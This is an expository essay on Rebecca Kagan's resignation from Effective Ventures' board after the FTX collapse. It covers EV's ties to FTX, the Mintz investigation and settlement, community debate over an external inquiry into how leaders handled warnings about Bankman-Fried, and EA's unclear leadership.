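Effective Ventures (EV) let projects without their own legal entity hire staff and take tax-deductible donations. Its UK and US charities each had its own board. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, EV housed about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA conferences and the EA Forum. The projects had a combined budget of over $100 million, but neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer board members made the main decisions.

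### EV's ties to FTX and the board of three

EV took money from FTX and shared senior people with it. Nick Beckstead, who sat on the US board, ran the FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and sat on the UK board, advised the foundation. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was on CEA's board until 2019 and had worked there for about two months before he started his trading firm, Alameda Research.

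Kagan's two colleagues on the US board in January 2023 were Beckstead and Nicole Ross. Beckstead stayed out of FTX matters because of his conflict of interest, so Kagan and Ross had to handle them. Even after EV hired chief executives, the boards met twice a week for months.

On its lawyers' advice, EV also restricted what staff and board members could say publicly about FTX. Kagan and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a member of the UK board, had meant to explain this policy in public, but both resigned first.

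### What Kagan said about leaving

According to the April 2023 notice, Kagan resigned because she disagreed with the boards' "strategy and approach during the past few months", and she planned to say more herself. Zach Robinson, the interim chief executive of EV US, and Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy joined the board. One Forum commenter pointed out that all four remaining members worked or had worked for Open Philanthropy, so people with ties to the movement's largest funder now governed its main charity.

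Kagan first wrote about her reasons on 3 April 2024, in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*. She explained that she had dropped her earlier plan because writing was "very costly" to her and she believed it would make no difference. She had resigned over significant disagreements with the EV board and EA's leadership, especially about what they did before and after the FTX crisis. Her account goes further than the official notice, which mentioned only the boards and the preceding few months.

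She agreed with the boards' decisions to repay the FTX bankruptcy estate, turn EV's projects into separate organisations and essentially disband EV. But she thought the movement was not on track to learn from its relationship with FTX. According to Kagan, some leaders ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the community to FTX. After the fraud came out, she said, they were uninterested in reforms or investigations. This made her worry about how much harm the movement might do in future.

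Kagan asked for an external investigation, with public results, into the mistakes made in the community's relationship with FTX. She also wanted more clarity about who, if anyone, leads EA and what they are responsible for. She did not plan to work on either project, and suggested CEA as a logical place for both. CEA was an awkward choice for the investigation because it was part of EV and had its own history with Bankman-Fried. Hiring an outside investigator would help, but the client usually sets the scope of an investigation and pays for it.

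Kagan named no individuals and did not say what the warning signs were, who had seen them or which board decisions she had opposed. One commenter asked which mistakes she meant and who had made them. Another, David Mathers, argued that insiders who stay vague either help others escape responsibility for serious wrongdoing or make forgivable mistakes sound worse than they were. The criticism is fair, because readers cannot check her charge from the post alone and every leader of the period falls under suspicion. But she may have had little choice, since a former board member can still owe legal duties to the charity and anyone who makes accusations risks a libel suit. She offered to discuss her reasons with people individually.

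### The investigation EV had already commissioned

EV had hired the law firm Mintz soon after the collapse. In *EV updates*, Robinson (2023) announced that the firm had finished its investigation in September 2023, after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the criminal fraud. Jason Halperin, who led the work and had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor, confirmed this in a comment. He added that witnesses at Bankman-Fried's trial had testified that only four people knew, including Bankman-Fried.

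| | EV's investigation | The investigation Kagan wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | EV's relationship with FTX and Alameda | Mistakes in the whole EA community's relationship with FTX |
| Main purpose | Prepare for legal action and find any wrongdoing at EV | Learn from the mistakes and avoid future harm |
| Publication | The main finding only | Findings shared publicly |

Kagan described EV's investigation as narrow and mainly about legal exposure, which may slightly understate its scope. Robinson later explained that EV had also wanted to find out whether anyone in an influential position had acted in a way that should affect whether they kept it. Rob Bensinger, who argued for a wider inquiry in the comments on Kagan's post, also conceded that he might have overstated how narrow the investigation was. But EV published no findings on those broader matters. Robinson wrote that publishing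 further details could expose what people had said in confidence and waive legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court.

Mintz's finding does not contradict Kagan. She accused leaders of ignoring warnings about Bankman-Fried's character, and they could have done so without knowing that he was stealing from customers.

The same announcement covered the settlement with the FTX estate, in which the two charities paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Larks, a commenter, noted that this was about 90 percent of what EV had ever received from them, and that EV kept the rest. The remaining money dated from 2018 and 2019, and another commenter, Jason, thought the sums were too small for the estate to sue over.

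### Whether an inquiry would help to catch fraud

Ben West, whom MacAskill counted among the movement's senior figures, expected to learn little from an investigation. He argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud. A bank that relied on its executives hearing gossip would have terrible risk management, and after a fraud its first response should not be to ask how they could have interpreted the gossip better. West thought it more useful to study financial controls, and suggested that companies founded to earn money for charity could adopt some of the rules that apply to listed companies.

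Ian Turner asked why anyone would expect charities to notice a fraud that professional investors had missed. The investors had more access to the company and more money at stake. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that investors have less reason to care about fraud than it seems. If an investor sees a 25 percent chance that a company is fraudulent and worthless, and a 75 percent chance that the investment will triple, the average return is still 2.25 times the stake, so the investment can look attractive.

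A charity, by contrast, may have to return the money years later, pay lawyers and explain to the public why it praised the donor. Jason therefore thought charities should demand outside assurances before accepting very large gifts from some sources. He believed FTX's mixing of customers' money with its own would have alarmed a competent forensic accountant within days. He did not claim that EA organisations could have found this with the access they had.

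For this purpose, West has the better argument. A charity can ask for an audit without first finding out who heard which rumour about Bankman-Fried. Habryka countered that leaders still relied on rumours as their main defence, and that a detailed account of the failure might persuade them to look for something better. That is possible, but West replied that people who want better controls should work on the controls. He thought the real difficulties were that few people in EA understood fraud management and that the usual methods depend on a risk manager with formal authority, which nobody in the movement had.

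### Whether an inquiry would help to judge leaders

The case for an inquiry is much stronger if its purpose is to find out how leaders used the information they had. Mathers objected to the word "rumour" because former colleagues had reported seeing specific acts of serious dishonesty. He wanted to know whether any leader had thought Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest but backed him anyway because the expected benefits were so large. Bensinger supported an inquiry but was more cautious about that test. He pointed out that everyone has some chance of turning out to be dishonest, so a leader's decision has to be judged by how strong the evidence was at the time.

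Press reports give some idea of what Kagan may have meant. Time magazine reported that Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy about Bankman-Fried's honesty and business ethics years before the collapse. MacAskill has said the complaints he heard were about poor management and excessive risk-taking. The New Yorker reported that in July 2022 someone warned a private online group of EA leaders that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation. MacAskill told the magazine that he did not recall seeing the messages.

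These accounts don't establish who received each warning, how detailed it was or what the recipients did next. Those facts matter in judging whether someone made a reasonable mistake or should no longer hold a senior position. They would also help in designing safeguards, because a warning that never reached the board requires a different remedy from one the board read and dismissed.

Some commenters thought the broad picture was clear enough. One thought that probably nobody outside FTX had been complicit, that various people had misjudged Bankman-Fried, and that each person or organisation should reflect on their own part. But that approach would leave the people who made the mistakes to assess themselves. Bensinger also considered the objection that FTX was a poor case to learn from, because hindsight would make small errors look terrible and people would want scapegoats. He partly agreed,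 but replied that problems such as a habit of fudging the truth may be easier to see when the stakes are high.

It is unclear how many insiders agreed with Kagan. A commenter who had worked on possible reforms to EA institutions had the impression that few other board members or executives shared her criticisms, and attributed most of the departures to stress. Investigators could have asked board members in confidence whether they had similar concerns, and reported how many did.

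### The practical obstacles

Bensinger spoke to an unnamed person who had helped with the movement's response to the collapse, and who blamed the lack of an inquiry mainly on time and logistics. The person said that lawyers were telling people not to talk about FTX, that some relevant meetings were covered by confidentiality rules, and that a court could demand an investigator's notes. Law firms knew how to investigate but were not well suited to this sort of inquiry. Many leaders also thought they already knew what had happened and found it fairly uninteresting. Habryka thought reputation played a larger part than this account suggested. He believed leaders had set an impossibly high standard for any inquiry because a bad one would embarrass them.

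The legal risk was real. The Alameda bankruptcy estate had sued Beckstead, and the case ended only the month before Kagan's post. In April 2024 a CEA employee told Bensinger that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was still investigating EV UK. A frank account for an EA audience might have hurt EV in that inquiry. A commenter replied that this didn't justify avoiding the parts of an investigation that did not involve the UK charity.

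Cost was another obstacle to a wider inquiry. EV spent more than $750,000 in legal fees on the Mintz investigation and related work, and donors might have preferred to spend any further money on something else.

Most of the legal obstacles have since shrunk. Bankman-Fried's trial is over, EV has settled with the estate and the Charity Commission has finished its inquiry. Robinson later raised a more lasting objection, arguing that people with new information have little incentive to share it and that an investigator would probably have to promise them anonymity, which would make the findings too vague to restore trust. He also thought that sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside EA and that an outsider would struggle to understand the movement.

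Robinson's last point would count against investigating almost any close-knit institution, and investigators do learn how unfamiliar organisations work. Access is a harder problem, because nobody could have compelled witnesses to answer. Even so, an investigator could publish a dated list of the warnings and the organisations that received them without identifying the people who passed them on. Kagan was right that the movement needed such an account, though she was probably too optimistic if she expected it to settle every dispute about who knew what.

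### Who leads effective altruism?

Kagan wrote that confusion about leadership had indirectly caused a lot of harm, and that she agreed with many of MacAskill's points on the subject. She was probably referring to his June 2023 post, *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* (MacAskill, 2023). MacAskill argued there that the movement had the worst of both worlds, because outsiders often saw it as a single organisation but it lacked the coordination and clear chain of decisions that a single organisation would have.

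Nobody owns the name "effective altruism", and no one can be dismissed from the movement. CEA did not see itself as controlling the community. MacAskill wrote that when something went wrong, often nobody was formally responsible for it or for making sure that somebody was. He compared EA to a "do-ocracy", in which whoever wants something done does it. He worried that readers would think leaders were trying to disown responsibility.

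The same post shows why they might. Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 percent of the funding for building the movement, and EV housed most of the work. MacAskill listed 17 senior figures, including himself, who had all held positions at Open Philanthropy or senior positions at EV. These people could decide a great deal through grants, invitations and public praise, with or without formal authority over EA.

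MacAskill distinguished several kinds of responsibility, using the example of a child drowning in a pond. A lifeguard has formal responsibility because the job includes rescuing swimmers. A passer-by who wades in to help takes on some responsibility by getting involved, and anyone able to help has another kind of responsibility for that reason alone. In the case of FTX, this suggests that a leader who publicly endorsed Bankman-Fried took on some responsibility for checking him, even if vetting donors was nobody's job.

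In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill cautiously favoured less centralisation, partly because he thought a central body would have little power to enforce its decisions. But he counted the handling of people who might harm the movement among the best arguments for more centralisation, and he gave associating with a very public new donor as an example of a decision that affects everyone. He also suggested an organisation to monitor major risks to EA. Kagan made the more modest request for clarity about who was responsible for what, rather than for a leader, and this would be useful whether or not the movement was centralised.

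### The response and the break-up of EV

Robinson had become CEA's chief executive about six weeks before Kagan's post. He replied that he had contacted her and considered the issues a priority, but had just started a planned six-week break and wanted to wait until he could discuss them thoroughly. A commenter pointed out that Robinson had just written about FTX in the Washington Post, where he described EV's leadership changes as part of its reforms.

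In summer 2024 a pseudonymous Forum user wrote a long post that compared leaders' statements with press reports and supported Kagan's call for an investigation. The user thought it extremely unlikely that any EA leader had known about the fraud or should have foreseen it, but wanted an independent investigation of how they had handled the warnings. The user also objected to Robinson citing the board changes as evidence of reform, since Kagan was one of the people who had left and had done so in protest.

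The turnover is weak evidence that anyone was held accountable. Every member of both boards eventually left, but for different reasons, including burnout, conflicts of interest and a misconduct case unrelated to FTX. According to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel had wanted to leave the UK board about a year earlier but stayed to help EV through the crisis.

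EV did make substantial changes. In 2022 some of its projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so EV introduced stricter budgets and hired more experienced finance staff. Board members began declaring conflicts of interest at every vote. EV also started doing background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson doubted that these checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX, and thought that uncovering it would have taken at least an expert financial audit. Robinson's view supports Jason's proposal more than it supports a better system for sharing rumours.

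Robinson had announced in December 2023 that EV would turn all its projects into independent organisations over the next one to two years. Separation means a lawsuit against one project no longer threatens the others, and each can have a board with time to supervise it. CEA has since left EV, and Robinson has described CEA's role as "stewardship" of EA, a larger role than it claimed in 2023. That partly meets Kagan's second request, but if CEA's duties aren't defined, people may still be unsure whom to hold responsible.

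The Charity Commission's inquiry came closest to the investigation Kagan wanted, since it was external and ended with a published report. The Commission found no evidence that EV UK had failed to manage conflicts of interest over FTX Foundation money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But it examined only one charity and did not try to establish how the wider movement had dealt with warnings about Bankman-Fried. In August 2024 Evan Gaensbauer, a longtime member of the community, volunteered to start investigating that himself. No findings from him have turned up, and no public external investigation of the kind Kagan requested had surfaced by December 2026.
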